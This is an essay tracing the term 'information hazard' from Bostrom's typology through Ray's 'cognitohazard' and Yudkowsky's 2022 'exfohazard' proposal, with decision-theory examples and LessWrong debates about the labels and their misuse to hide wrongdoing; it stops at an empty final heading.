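# "Exfohazard" and "infohazard": Yudkowsky's 2022 proposal and how the words have been used since

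## What "information hazard" meant before 2022

An information hazard, or "infohazard", is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and people who work on biosecurity and on the risk of human extinction adopted it. It covers very different kinds of harm. The genome of the smallpox virus, which is in the public domain, is an information hazard because somebody might use it to recreate the virus, though reading it does the reader no harm. The ending of a film is also an information hazard, but it harms only the person who hears it early and so enjoys the film less. In July 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of artificial intelligence and founded the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed in *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* to keep "infohazard" for information that harms the person who knows it and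 to call the socially dangerous kind "exfohazard". By then the older term had been in use for more than a decade, and people had already tried at least once to clarify its meaning.

### Bostrom's definition and typology

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The abstract of his 2009 draft has the same wording, so the term is slightly older than its usual date of 2011.

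Bostrom's broad definition excludes false information, because many of its harms are obvious, such as when someone takes a carcinogenic drug believing it is safe. It also excludes orders, such as a dictator's command to invade a country, because they do harm as acts rather than through the information they convey. Bostrom did not try to work out how common information hazards are or how their harms compare with the benefits of the same knowledge, so calling something an information hazard is not in itself an argument for hiding it. He thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard.

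Information can also be a hazard without ever causing harm. In *What are information hazards?* (2020), an explainer for the research group Convergence Analysis, Michael Aird pointed out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. Where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, he preferred "potential information hazard", since otherwise the label would apply to all biological research.

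Whether something counts as an information hazard depends on whose point of view is taken. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the criminal suffers, and this may be a good thing. Bostrom would not class it as a risk in general, but it is an information hazard for the criminal.

Bostrom sorted these hazards along two axes. One is the form in which the information travels, and here he distinguished six modes:

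- **Data:** specific details are dangerous, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- **Idea:** the general thought is enough without the details. The notion of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer needs.
- **Attention:** talk about something already public points an adversary towards it, and saves him a search through countless other ways of doing harm.
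- **Template:** people copy a bad model, sometimes without noticing.
- **Signaling:** an act gives away something about the person who performs it. Serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves.
- **Evocation:** a vivid telling sets off states of mind that a dry account of the same facts would leave alone.

Bostrom's other axis is the kind of harm, which includes adversarial risks, damage to social norms and markets, errors of reasoning, the loss of valuable experiences, and the dangers of technological development. The same information can be classified on both axes. For example, a weapon blueprint that spies carry to a hostile state is a data hazard by its form and an enemy hazard by its effect.

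Four of Bostrom's types matter for what came later, including data hazards and enemy hazards. "Data hazard" describes only the form of the information, so it leaves open who gains and who loses. An enemy hazard arises when information makes an actual or potential enemy stronger. Bostrom's main example is military research, where a country develops a weapon, a rival steals or copies the design, and the weapon is used against the country in the next war. He suggested that the United States might therefore hold back from developing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would do the most damage to a country as dependent on electronics as the United States is.

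A competitiveness hazard doesn't require ill will. Bostrom's example is a job applicant who loses out to a rival who knew more. The rival's knowledge harms the applicant, but it may make no difference to anyone else which of them gets the job. Bostrom illustrates spoiler hazard with his father, who used to miss important football matches while at work and would avoid the news until he could watch the repeat. Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen the match live, would drop hints until the result was obvious.

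Bostrom's definition therefore covers at least three situations. The first is knower-harming information. A spoiler is a mild case, but Bostrom also gave graver ones, such as a dying mother who would spend her last days in despair if a letter about her son's death reached her in time. The second is ordinary secrets, which one party wants to keep and another, such as an enemy or business rival, would gain by learning. The third is collectively destructive information, which does not harm its holder but endangers society if many people have it. Bostrom's nearest type is "development hazard", which he separated from the adversarial risks because it does not depend on an existing rivalry. For example, the technology in question might be prone to severe accidents or lend itself to abuse by many kinds of people and states. He admitted that the boundary was vague. His phrase "cause harm" does not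 specify who is harmed, and although he named several narrow types of harm to the knower, he had no name for all of them together, a gap Aird also noticed nine years later.

### The narrower sense and its fictional relatives

By 2020 some people were using "infohazard" only for information that harms whoever knows it. The clearest report of this is Georgia Ray's LessWrong post *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology* (2020), published under the name eukaryote. Ray had heard the word used in Bostrom's sense by people discussing dual-use biology, which is research that can serve both medicine and weapons, and the danger of publishing its methods. In what she called more esoteric conversations, she had heard it used only in the narrower sense. Aird saw the same narrowing and called it a misuse.

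Examples of the narrow sense come readily from fiction. Ray's model case was David Langford's 1988 short story "BLIT", in which a fractal image called a basilisk kills anyone who sees it. *On infohazards*, a blog post from November 2020, cites older examples, including the play in *The King in Yellow* that drives its readers mad and the forbidden texts in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. The post defines an infohazard as a piece of information, not necessarily true, that by itself overturns a person's worldview. It then refers readers to Bostrom for a fuller taxonomy, although Bostrom included only true information.

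Bostrom knew this tradition and mentioned the literary "motif of harmful sensation", with Medusa as an example. He also gave a real case from 1997, when a strobe effect in a Japanese cartoon sent 685 children to hospital by ambulance. But he discussed these examples under just one of dozens of subtypes. Readers who first met the word in horror stories could easily mistake that subtype for the whole subject.

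The other likely source is the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction site whose stories take the form of files kept by a secret organisation that locks up anomalous objects. Its writers use "infohazard" as a technical term, and the SCP Wiki's *Dr. Mackenzie's Glossary of Terms* defines it as something "dangerous to know about". That is very close to the narrow sense that Ray heard, so a borrowing is plausible, though the similarity doesn't show where any particular speaker picked up the word.

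### Ray's proposal, and what she borrowed

Ray published her post on 2 February 2020. She wanted to leave "infohazard" to Bostrom and the biosecurity researchers, because Bostrom's circle had coined it and were using it in their professional work, and to find another word for information that harms the person who knows it. Detailed schematics for a nuclear weapon would not need the new word, since they are not expected to hurt the person who builds the weapon, only the people he might use it on. Her example of information that harms the knower was that Amazon will deliver a five-pound bag of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet, at any time. This is a danger to someone who loves Swedish Fish, such as Ray herself, but not to someone who dislikes them, so the hazard depends on the knower as well as the fact.

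One commenter thought Bostrom's list made a new word unnecessary, and classified the Swedish Fish as one of his "temptation" hazards.

The first version of the post proposed "memetic hazard". Aird objected in the comments that the phrase suggested something else, and Ray replaced it with "cognitohazard" soon after posting. She credited the word to the SCP Foundation and believed that its writers used it the same way, but the site's own definitions differ from hers. The table compares the forum usage with SCP Wiki's *Glossary of Terms* and its *SCP Tagging Guide*, which authors follow when they label their stories.

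| Word | On the SCP Wiki | On the forum in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| infohazard | Takes effect when people know of the thing or describe it, even if they never perceive it | For Ray, any information that could do harm, as in Bostrom |
| cognitohazard | Takes effect when people perceive the thing; hearing about it does nothing | For Ray, information that harms the person who knows it |
| memetic | Spreads from person to person, with no further need of the original object | Disputed: either knower-harming information or harmful ideas that spread |

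By the SCP definitions, Langford's basilisk is a cognitohazard, because it harms people who see it but not people who only hear that it exists. The Swedish Fish fact affects people through knowledge alone, so the SCP Wiki would call it an infohazard. Ray's scheme puts both under "cognitohazard" and uses "infohazard" more broadly than the fiction writers do. The SCP distinction between perceiving and knowing appears on more than one page, including Dr. Mackenzie's glossary, which dates from when the site's catalogue numbers stopped at 5999. The site is less consistent on memetics. Dr. Mackenzie treats it as a branch of cognitohazards, while the tagging guide keeps it separate because memetic information is itself infectious.

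This doesn't rule out Ray's proposal, since a word can change meaning when it is borrowed. But a reader who knew the SCP stories would have had to unlearn two definitions to follow her.

### The dispute over "memetic hazard"

The argument under Ray's post continued after she changed the word. Aird argued from the root of the term that a meme is a unit of culture that passes between minds, and that true information is only one kind of meme. He thought "memetic hazard" should therefore be broader than Bostrom's term and cover harm from any ideas that spread, true or false, including when a catchy or simplified version of an idea crowds out the careful one. He had a stake in the definition because he and his colleagues were about to publish a piece that used the phrase this way. Another commenter also wanted to keep "memetic" for how a belief spreads, regardless of its effect on the person who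 receives it.

A commenter who had worked on information hazards for some time replied that the phrase already had a meaning. Several people had asked the commenter how information hazards relate to memetic hazards, by which they meant harm to the knower. As a comparison, the commenter cited the Council of Europe, the Council of the European Union and the European Council, three different bodies whose names newcomers still mix up. The commenter argued that if Aird's sense only partly caught on, two almost identical phrases would survive, one for roughly a subset of information hazards and one for a superset, and everybody would have to learn the difference and explain it to others.

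The commenter granted that authors should change a new term quickly if several people find it confusing. The commenter thought inherited terms were different, because it's usually easier to memorise one bad name than to remember how it relates to a better one. The commenter considered it worst to take a name from one thing, give it to another, and then invent a new name for the first.

The defender of the old usage agreed that it was odd, but found that some people online used "cognitohazard" for a harmful idea that also makes people who hold it want to pass it on. The defender was willing to switch to that word if most others did and if the other concept got its own name. Aird became less confident about claiming the phrase, but still hoped that people would stop using it for information that harms those who know it.

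Aird had the better argument about the meaning of "memetic", and the SCP Wiki's definitions support it. The argument about the downside depends instead on how many people already used the phrase in the old sense. The only evidence of this in the thread was one person's experience and a few web searches, so nobody could say how large the downside would be.

### Sandberg's direct and external hazards

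The same commenter wanted a word that was catchy enough for conversation and sober enough for technical writing, and thought "memetic hazard" was catchy but not sober enough. "Direct information hazard", a phrase from Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, was too dry for conversation. People were using it by February 2020, and Aird listed it, along with "knowledge hazard", among the names he liked for harm to the person who knows the information.

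According to the EA Forum's *Information hazard* entry, Sandberg spoke on the subject on 5 July 2020 at an online meetup for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. Liu and Writer describe his scheme second-hand in *Can knowledge hurt you?*, the script of a 2025 video by the educational channel Rational Animations. In their account, a direct information hazard is knowledge that by its nature poses a risk to the knower. An external information hazard is knowledge that would allow someone to cause harm more generally, through malice or incompetence.

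Liu and Writer describe a group between these two, "state of mind" hazards, which harm the knower only under some further condition. A spoiler, for example, harms only someone who meant to finish the book. Learning that one can order sweets in bulk is another example. Ray would have called both cognitohazards. Using "direct" to mean simply "harms the knower" is therefore looser than the 2020 lecture's usage, at least as Liu and Writer report it.

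The external class is broad as well. Liu and Writer's examples include classified military plans, corporate trade secrets and a simpler way to make fentanyl. Somebody posted the fentanyl recipe anonymously online in the 1990s, and illegal laboratories used it to produce far more of the drug. A leaked trade secret costs one company money and helps its competitor, while the recipe contributed to a wave of overdose deaths among people who had no part in any rivalry. Sandberg's terms only separate harm to the knower from harm to others, so they put both in the same class.

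## The 2022 proposal and the reasoning behind the distinction

Yudkowsky opened his post of 15 July 2022 by asking readers to suppose there was a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of common household materials. Knowing the method would not directly hurt an ordinary person, and it might even help them, because they could conquer somewhere or sell the method to someone who could. Society as a whole would still rather nobody knew it than everybody did.

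His more realistic example was the DNA sequence of smallpox. He would much rather nobody knew it, though he didn't expect seeing it to harm his own thinking. One commenter admitted to saving the sequence in a text file on learning that it was available, without being sure it was the right one. By contrast, people who are halfway through a novel usually avoid learning its ending.

Yudkowsky wanted to keep "infohazard" for information about which a person would say, "Don't tell me that", such as spoilers for a novel. A reader might pay a penny to avoid a spoiler they would otherwise run into. People on Reddit and Discord hide the endings of books behind spoiler tags to protect readers. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the usual reason for secrecy, which is to benefit the person keeping the secret at the expense of the person who doesn't know it.

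People can say "Don't tell me that" only if they have some idea what the information is, as they do after a spoiler warning. The dying mother in Bostrom's example doesn't know that the letter is about her son's death, so she can't ask anyone to keep it from her. The test can be applied to her only by considering what she would want if she understood the choice.

Yudkowsky separated the two kinds because "infohazard" had picked up "strange and mystical connotations" from its use for information that harms the knower. He worried about applying the same word to information that people allege to be dangerous in a much more mundane way. He didn't say in the short post what would go wrong, but a newcomer might think that reading a virus's genome could damage the mind, or might dismiss a serious warning about the genome as horror fiction.

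The LessWrong post is a shortened version of an essay Yudkowsky had posted on Facebook. According to a commenter who had read the essay, Yudkowsky also discussed "classified" there as a name for socially dangerous information. The commenter agreed with him that the word was inadequate.

### Taylor's argument about conflict

Part of the reasoning behind the post came from an exchange seven months earlier. On 2 December 2021 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argued on LessWrong that "infohazard" mostly describes conflicts of interest. She said it's easy to think of cases where information does harm if the people involved want different things, but much harder if they all want the same thing. She concluded that a group treating infohazards as an important idea is some evidence that its members' interests conflict.

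Taylor first supported this with a count of 33 types of hazard in Bostrom's paper, which she sorted by the discussion that accompanied each one.

| Taylor's group | Number of types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly adversarial | 12 | Enemy, competitiveness and data hazards |
| Include adversarial situations | 5 | Norm and robot hazards |
| Ambiguously adversarial | 2 | Evocation hazard; distraction and temptation hazards, counted as one |
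| Significantly misaligned interests | 2 | De-biasing hazard, where one person's bias had been useful to society |
| Mostly departures from ideal rationality | 12 | Spoiler, disappointment and biasing hazards |

Taylor acknowledged that the count was not a particularly strong argument, since the paper's examples might be a biased selection. She classed data hazards as adversarial because Bostrom goes on to discuss a malicious user, but a careless laboratory could do as much damage with the same data. One commenter made a similar point about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. The commenter thought the main danger was know-how reaching laboratories with too little protection against airborne infection, rather than an attacker copying a published sequence. Another replied that both could be big problems. A laboratory accident involves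 no adversary, although the people who take the risk and the people who bear it may still have different interests.

### Why an ideal agent can't expect to lose by learning

Taylor's second support was a theorem from decision theory that a rational agent cannot expect to be worse off for learning something, if learning it is free. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, in response to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on all the evidence to one based only on the jockey, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

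In an invented example of the theorem, someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 50%. Taking it is worth 6 in any weather. Going without is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, which averages 5, so the best choice without a forecast is to take the umbrella. With a perfect forecast, the person takes it only when it will rain, and gets 6 on wet days and 10 on dry ones. The average rises from 6 to 8, so the forecast is worth 2.

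In general, let W be the state of the world, a an act, o something the agent might observe, and u the value of the result. Then:

Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ E[u(W, a) | o] ≥ maxₐ Σₒ P(o) · E[u(W, a) | o] = maxₐ E[u(W, a)]

The left side is the value of observing first, which lets the agent choose the best act for each observation. The right side is the value of choosing one act without observing. An agent who observes first can still choose the same act every time, so the left side can't be smaller. Torsell explains that the two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the agent observes.

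The guarantee is about averages. Suppose the forecast is right 80% of the time. The person averages 8 on days with a dry forecast and 6 on days with a wet one, or 7 overall, which still beats the 6 they would get without a forecast. But on one day in ten the forecast is dry and it rains, and the person gets 0 instead of 6. Taylor allowed for such cases, which she described as true but misleading information. In expectation, useful information makes up for them.

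The agent must also be free to ignore what it learns. If the forecast is right only 55% of the time, leaving the umbrella at home after a dry forecast is worth 5.5 on average, so a sensible person takes the umbrella whatever the forecast and still gets 6. Someone who had to obey the forecast would average 5.75 and would be better off without it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a related result for a cautious agent who considers a range of probabilities and judges each policy by its worst expected outcome. Free information can have negative value for this agent if it has to act on what it observes, but not if it can choose a policy that ignores the observation.

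London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list further conditions. The agent's choice must not change how likely the different states of the world are, and the agent must later act consistently with its present plans. They also cite a 1971 result by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed that information can reduce welfare through how other people respond to it. This matters for smallpox, where the usual worry is what other people will do.

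### Spoilers and coffee shops

The theorem doesn't apply to spoilers, for a simpler reason. In the umbrella example, the payoff depends only on the weather and the umbrella, so the person's beliefs matter only as a guide to action. Suppose instead that a film is worth 10 to someone who doesn't know the ending and 4 to someone who does. A person who hears the ending will still watch the film, but they get 6 less from it, and they can't choose to forget what they heard.

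A defender of the theorem can argue that the loss of 6 means the information wasn't free, so the theorem doesn't apply. Either way, a spoiler can leave a rational person worse off. Taylor classed spoilers as departures from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for treating someone's choices as maximising expected value. That claim is stronger than it needs to be, because a person who enjoys suspense can have consistent preferences as long as the description of each outcome includes what the person knew while watching.

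Taylor also looked for a case where information harms people who share a goal. Alice and Bob want to meet for coffee but can't contact each other beforehand. Carol's is the only nearby shop they know, so they will probably both go there. Then Derek puts up a billboard for his shop, which is about as good as Carol's. Each now has to guess where the other will go, and if both pick at random, they will miss each other half the time.

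She had doubts about this example. If Derek's shop is clearly better, they will both go there and gain, and if it's clearly worse, they will both ignore it. The harm occurs only when the shops are about equally good, and Derek would have to know that they were. She added that his silence would then signal that the shops were about equal. This last objection is weak, because people who have never heard of Derek can't read anything into his silence.

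The example is narrow, but it doesn't depend on any conflict between Alice and Bob. The problem arises because both of them know what the billboard says. If Alice alone saw it and knew that Bob hadn't, she could go to Carol's.

Taylor used "self-infohazard" for information that leaves an individual worse off for knowing it. She concluded from the theorem that people should be suspicious when someone withholds information from another person supposedly for that person's own good. Cult leaders often tell their followers that they aren't ready for some piece of knowledge, which keeps the followers from judging the leaders. She also described a large technology company that told its engineers not to read the European Union's privacy law and gave them guidelines from its lawyers instead, mainly because the company couldn't follow the law literally and still provide its service. The policy also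 let the company say that it wasn't knowingly breaking the law.

Taylor pointed out that whoever withholds information must have chosen to learn it, and rarely seems to regret it. She took this as a sign that people apply one standard to themselves and another to those they claim to protect. This argument is strong against a cult leader but much weaker against a friend who won't spoil a film, since the friend has already enjoyed the surprise and loses nothing by knowing the ending.

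### Yudkowsky's reply about secrets

In the comments, Yudkowsky objected to using "infohazard" for ordinary conflicts. If A would rather B didn't know something, because knowing it benefits B and harms A, he argued that it can already be called a secret. Taylor had given an example from the computer game StarCraft, where a player who learns which units the opponent is building can prepare for the attack. By Yudkowsky's account, the opponent's plan is a secret. He thought such cases were common and that a technical word should be saved for two rarer ones: true information that harms the person who knows it, and true information that harms a group when the group knows it collectively.

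Taylor answered that Bostrom's definition includes secrets, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to propose a different taxonomy. She also pointed out that Nate Soares, who led Yudkowsky's own organisation, MIRI, had often used "infohazard" there in the broad sense, for potentially dangerous technological secrets. She said she had no reason to think these secrets would harm anyone at MIRI who knew them.

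In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky used "infohazard" for information that harms the person who knows it and for information that harms the group, but not for secrets. In the July 2022 post, he limited the word to harm to the knower and looked for another word for harm to the group. He then had three categories, while Bostrom had one.

The 2021 thread also dealt with whose idea of harm counts. One person suggested a fact about sex that might have led the Puritans of colonial Massachusetts to care less about women's pleasure. The reply was that this example judged the Puritans by somebody else's values, and that a true fact is an infohazard only if it makes individuals or groups do worse by their own standards. Yudkowsky's 2022 test similarly depends on what the hearer would want.

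### How information can help each person and hurt everyone

Information can harm a group even if each member gains by knowing it. Take a second invented example, in which a piece of information is worth $10 to each person who has it, in a population of 1,000,000. Each person who has it also imposes a cost of $0.001 on everyone, including themselves.

The first person to learn it gains $9.999, after subtracting their own share of the cost. The other 999,999 people lose a tenth of a cent each, or about $1,000 in total. This is a negative externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who gains. If everyone learns the information, each person gains $10 but loses $1,000, and ends up $990 worse off than if nobody had learned it.

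However many others already know the information, each person who learns it gains $9.999. Once 10,000 people know it, the total cost to each person has cancelled the $10 gain for those who know and left everyone else $10 worse off. So nobody in this population would say "Don't tell me that", though all of them would vote for a rule that kept the information from everyone.

This is consistent with the theorem, which compares one agent's prospects with and without a piece of information while everything else stays the same. Publishing the information also changes what a million other people do, and their actions affect the agent. In his remark about household nuclear weapons, Yudkowsky compares a world where everybody knows with one where nobody does.

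The harm in his own examples would be spread less evenly, because most people who knew how to make a weapon would never make one. But the same averages can apply to a weapon. If one in a million people who knew the method would use it, and would do $1 billion of damage, then each additional person who learned it would add an expected cost of $1,000, as in the example. The $10 benefit isn't essential either. Someone may gain nothing from reading the smallpox genome, but its spread is no less dangerous.

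Another comment in the 2021 thread added that secrets exist among rational agents, whereas the other two kinds exist only among "causal decision theorists, humans, and other such weird creatures". A causal decision theorist judges an act only by what it will itself cause. In the population of a million, such an agent would use the information, because they would lose $10 by holding back and save only a tenth of a cent. The comment did not elaborate, but the reasoning is probably that ideally rational agents would find a way to hold back together. People sometimes do this through laws and treaties, but for information as dangerous as a cheap nuclear weapon they would have to do it almost perfectly.

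### Sorting the cases

The table applies Yudkowsky's distinctions to some of these examples and a few new ones. "Society" here means people in general, rather than one party who wants the information withheld.

| Information | Effect on the knower | Effect on society if it spreads | Yudkowsky's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending of a novel | Harmful | Little, apart from the harm to each knower | Infohazard |
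| The smallpox genome | Roughly neutral | Harmful | Exfohazard |
| A cheap method for making nuclear weapons | Helpful on average | Harmful | Exfohazard |
| An opponent's plan in a game | Helpful | Little | Secret |
| A product defect that the maker has hidden | Helpful | Helpful | Secret |
| A sight that harms viewers and makes some of them attack others | Harmful | Harmful | No single word |

The last row comes from the film *Bird Box* (2018), which Taylor discussed as a popular depiction of a self-infohazard. Most people who see the film's monster die, and a few survive and try to force others to look at it. The sight passes the "Don't tell me that" test, since nobody who understood the danger would want to look. But it also endangers people who haven't seen it. Yudkowsky describes collectively destructive information as helping the average hearer, which this sight doesn't do, so his scheme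 has no single word for something that causes both kinds of harm.

Information can also harm society simply by harming many of the people who know it. If somebody puts the ending of a popular novel on a billboard, thousands of readers lose some enjoyment, and society is worse off by the sum of their losses. Counting that sum as a separate social harm would turn every infohazard into an exfohazard once enough people knew it. The distinction works only if "social harm" means harm that one person's knowledge does to others.

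Keeping a secret can be good or bad for society. A manufacturer may want to hide a dangerous defect in its product, even though customers would be safer if they knew. Knowledge of the defect is an information hazard for the manufacturer in Bostrom's sense, while Yudkowsky would call it a secret. Calling it an exfohazard would be a mistake, because its spread helps almost everyone except the manufacturer.

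Trade secrets and military plans are harder to classify. Liu and Writer apply "exfohazard" to both, because they treat it as another name for Sandberg's external information hazards. A trade secret fits Yudkowsky's description of a secret much better. Whether a military plan is an exfohazard depends on who counts as society. A leak could be a disaster for nearly everyone in the country that made the plan. If society includes the enemy, the leak helps one side and harms the other, and the total effect depends on the war. For example, a leak that let a peaceful country prepare for an invasion might save lives on both sides.

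## Arguments over which word should carry which meaning

Yudkowsky published his post before he had the word "exfohazard". People discussing the longer essay on Facebook had suggested several names for collectively destructive information. He thought the best were "malinfo" and "sociohazard", and preferred the second. The LessWrong user shminux then made a pun, calling such information an "out-fo hazard" rather than an "in-fohazard". Yudkowsky edited the post to say that he liked "outfohazard" even better, then edited it again to say that his mind kept turning the word into "exfohazard", so he guessed that was what it should be. A commenter also suggested "exfohazard", along with "expohazard". Yudkowsky's edits are undated, so we can't tell from them who thought of "exfohazard" first.

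Other readers built words from "community". The person who proposed "commuhazard" came to prefer "communohazard", and another reader liked that the longer word also suggested "communicable". Neither word refers to information, so a flood or a riot might seem to qualify. "Communoinfohazard" would fix that, but it has seven syllables. "Recipe for destruction" had one supporter, who said its meaning was clear from the words alone. The phrase fits a method for making nuclear weapons, but not a hint that points an attacker towards a public document.

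### Bostrom's prior claim to the word

Some commenters accepted Yudkowsky's distinction but thought he had given the new word to the wrong half of it. One considered Bostrom's paper the Schelling point for "infohazard", the definition people would converge on without consulting each other, and thought that redefining the word would only confuse them. *Types of information hazards*, an EA Forum page that sets out Bostrom's definitions by mode and effect, gives this view some support. The same commenter usually heard "infohazard" applied to things like smallpox, which endanger everyone.

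The commenter Buck made the fullest counterproposal. He wanted "infohazard" to mean collectively destructive information, because he thought that concept was more important and came up more often. Information that harms the knower would be called a "cognitohazard", as in Ray's 2020 post. He also argued that Yudkowsky had more influence over the people who took "infohazard" to mean harm to the knower, so he would find it easier to change their habits than everybody else's.

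These two arguments lead to different definitions. If Bostrom's paper determines the meaning, "infohazard" covers far more than collective dangers. One person pointed out in reply that "harm" in his definition doesn't mean net harm, and that it includes the harm to a job applicant who loses to a better-informed rival. The appeal to precedent therefore supports Ray, who left Bostrom's whole category unchanged, and counts against Buck almost as much as against Yudkowsky.

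| Proposal | Knower-harming information | Collectively destructive information | Everything Bostrom covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, 2020 | cognitohazard | no separate word | infohazard |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | infohazard | exfohazard | no word offered |
| Buck, 2022 | cognitohazard | infohazard | no word offered |
| Another commenter, 2022 | cognitohazard | sociohazard | no word offered; drop "infohazard" |

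The commenter who had appealed to Bostrom answered that the word's broad meaning does no harm in practice. If they call writing about a certain AI deployment "infohazardous", they argued, everyone knows they don't mean that it would help a competitor. This is probably true among colleagues, but Yudkowsky was worried about listeners who lack that context and associate the word with something mystical.

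Bostrom's paper gives people a common reference, but not everyone who appeals to it keeps to its definition. A comment under *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* says that, following Bostrom, calling something an infohazard merely means that it's damaging information. The comment's example is an argument with a false conclusion, which might mislead people, but Bostrom limited the term to true information.

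The commenters could judge which sense is more common only from their own experience. One of the later comments under *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* is by someone, presumably Ray, who had proposed "cognitohazard" a few years earlier. The commenter had occasionally seen the broad sense used in biodefence and had very rarely seen the word used for information that harms the person who knows it, and still thought it fair to let Bostrom and the people who use the word in their work keep it. The commenter added that usage in AI might be different.

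Another commenter had learned "infohazard" mainly from fiction, where it meant knowledge that harms the knower, and gave the web serial *Worth the Candle* as a recent example. This commenter thought it would be hard to get scholars to change their terminology and harder to get novelists to do so, and that even if every author switched to "cognitohazard", newcomers would probably treat such similar words as synonyms. Someone suggested asking the writers and editors of the SCP Foundation site to clarify their definitions, since most modern uses seemed to come from there, but thought it was probably too late.

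The fiction argument is good evidence that Buck's plan would leave many readers confused. It's weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's plan, which has to overcome the habits of biosecurity researchers instead. The fiction also isn't uniform, since the SCP Wiki glossary defines "infohazard" in a way that doesn't require the effect to fall on the person who knows of it. The glossary includes similar coinages, such as "bureaucratohazard", for something that affects bureaucracies so that the guilty escape blame. A reader who knows the site could easily take "exfohazard" for another of these, which is the association Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

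A problem with "cognitohazard" is that it sounds like something that damages thinking. One commenter, who suggested dropping "infohazard" as hopelessly ambiguous, thought "cognitohazard" suited basilisks and similar but more ordinary hazards. They didn't think it suited spoilers, which they wouldn't have called infohazards either. Another commenter said the damage is often to a person's mood rather than their reasoning. Spending a long time in online spaces full of violent or depressed people had made this commenter miserable, though they couldn't name any fact they had learned there that would do so by itself. They suspected that repetition was the cause, and mentioned Facebook moderators who came to believe the conspiracy theories they reviewed every day.

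These last comments concern the distinction as well as the label. Yudkowsky's "Don't tell me that" test works for a single fact, such as the ending of a novel, but works badly when no single message does the harm. The dispute over precedent is only about the labels, since Buck drew the same distinction as Yudkowsky but swapped the words.

### Whether "hazard" helps people hide wrongdoing

The user localdeity raised a more serious worry, based on Taylor's 2021 argument about conflicts of interest. Anyone who wants to suppress information for their own benefit has a reason to pretend it would harm people who learn it. The cult leaders Taylor described could also say that the truth would fracture the community.

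Bostrom's definition makes the pretence easier. In localdeity's example, people in an organisation have made a bad mistake, and somebody calls it an infohazard and says nobody should mention it publicly. This is correct by Bostrom's definition, since the news could harm the organisation. Listeners who know the definition have no grounds to object to the word, while others take it as a warning about something dangerous.

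localdeity compared this to a motte-and-bailey, a manoeuvre in which a speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one later. Suppose church officials call it an infohazard that a priest molested children twenty years ago. The bold claim is that churchgoers are so fragile that they are better off not knowing. If somebody objects, the officials can say they only meant that the news would distress many people and that the church should think carefully before releasing it. That is hard to deny, and the delay may last until the objectors have left.

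The commenter who had learned the word from fiction objected to "hazard" and would not use it for information that is harmless to the hearer but that somebody else wants hidden. They compared this use to plutocrats calling money "finance-hazard" because they want to keep people poor. The commenter assumed bad faith when someone called a thing a hazard without wanting protection from it. "Exfohazard" also contains "hazard", so the objection applies to it too. But ordinary English is less strict than the commenter supposed, since a locked fire exit is a hazard to the customers even if the shopkeeper who locked it is never in danger.

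A later comment similarly demanded that anyone who invokes exfohazards avoid learning them too. This is partly right, because each extra person who learns a dangerous method adds to the risk, even if that person is warning others about it. Someone who collects such methods out of curiosity while telling others to stay away is hard to defend. But an exfohazard doesn't hurt the person who knows it, so it isn't inconsistent for someone who already knows one to ask others not to spread it. Some people also need the knowledge to protect others. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can't refuse a request for smallpox genes unless it can recognise them.

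localdeity proposed that when someone says "infohazard" without qualification, listeners should take it to mean "information that I want suppressed" and be suspicious. Under this proposal, anyone with a good reason for secrecy would have to state it at the start, perhaps by using a more specific term such as "social infohazard" or "existential infohazard". Another commenter suggested spreading awareness of Bostrom's broad sense by using it where people normally wouldn't, for example in a sentence about a murderer who realises that his phone's location history is an infohazard because it connects him to the crime.

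localdeity also disliked the search for short words. Efficient codes give the shortest symbols to the commonest messages, so a community that wants a brief word for "information that should be suppressed" seems to expect to say it often. A reply gave a duller explanation: people who write blogs shorten phrases to make them catchy. The reply welcomed a richer vocabulary, provided people used it accurately and with goodwill. In any concrete case, though, they should put the special words aside and show how the information would hurt a particular person or group. localdeity agreed that the reasons were innocent but remained uncomfortable.

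One critic asked why localdeity, after complaining about a definition that suits corrupt people, had proposed one that still let them use the word. The critic thought it would be far easier to change the explicit definition that careful people use than the associations the word has for everybody else. The critic also objected that the remedy depended on wrongdoers continuing to use a word after it had become suspect, when they would more likely switch to whichever word people still understood as "harmful to us all". localdeity replied that the main benefit would come sooner, because careful people would notice the trick and object. In the long run, localdeity expected the suspicion to spread to the public or the word to fall out of use.

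The critic was right that substitution can happen to any word, including "exfohazard". If people accept it as the name for communal harm, a dishonest organisation has every reason to call its failures exfohazards. The narrower definition still helps listeners. Under Bostrom's definition, the organisation can defend the word by showing that it would suffer itself, whereas under Yudkowsky's it has to show that the public would suffer. That claim is usually false, and outsiders can dispute it.

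That advantage comes from the distinction, so "sociohazard" would provide it equally well. The advantage is weakest where an organisation's interests partly coincide with the public's. A charity might say that a scandal would drive away donors and so hurt the people it feeds. That harm may be real, and whether it justifies silence depends on facts that the charity knows better than its critics do.

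### Doing without jargon

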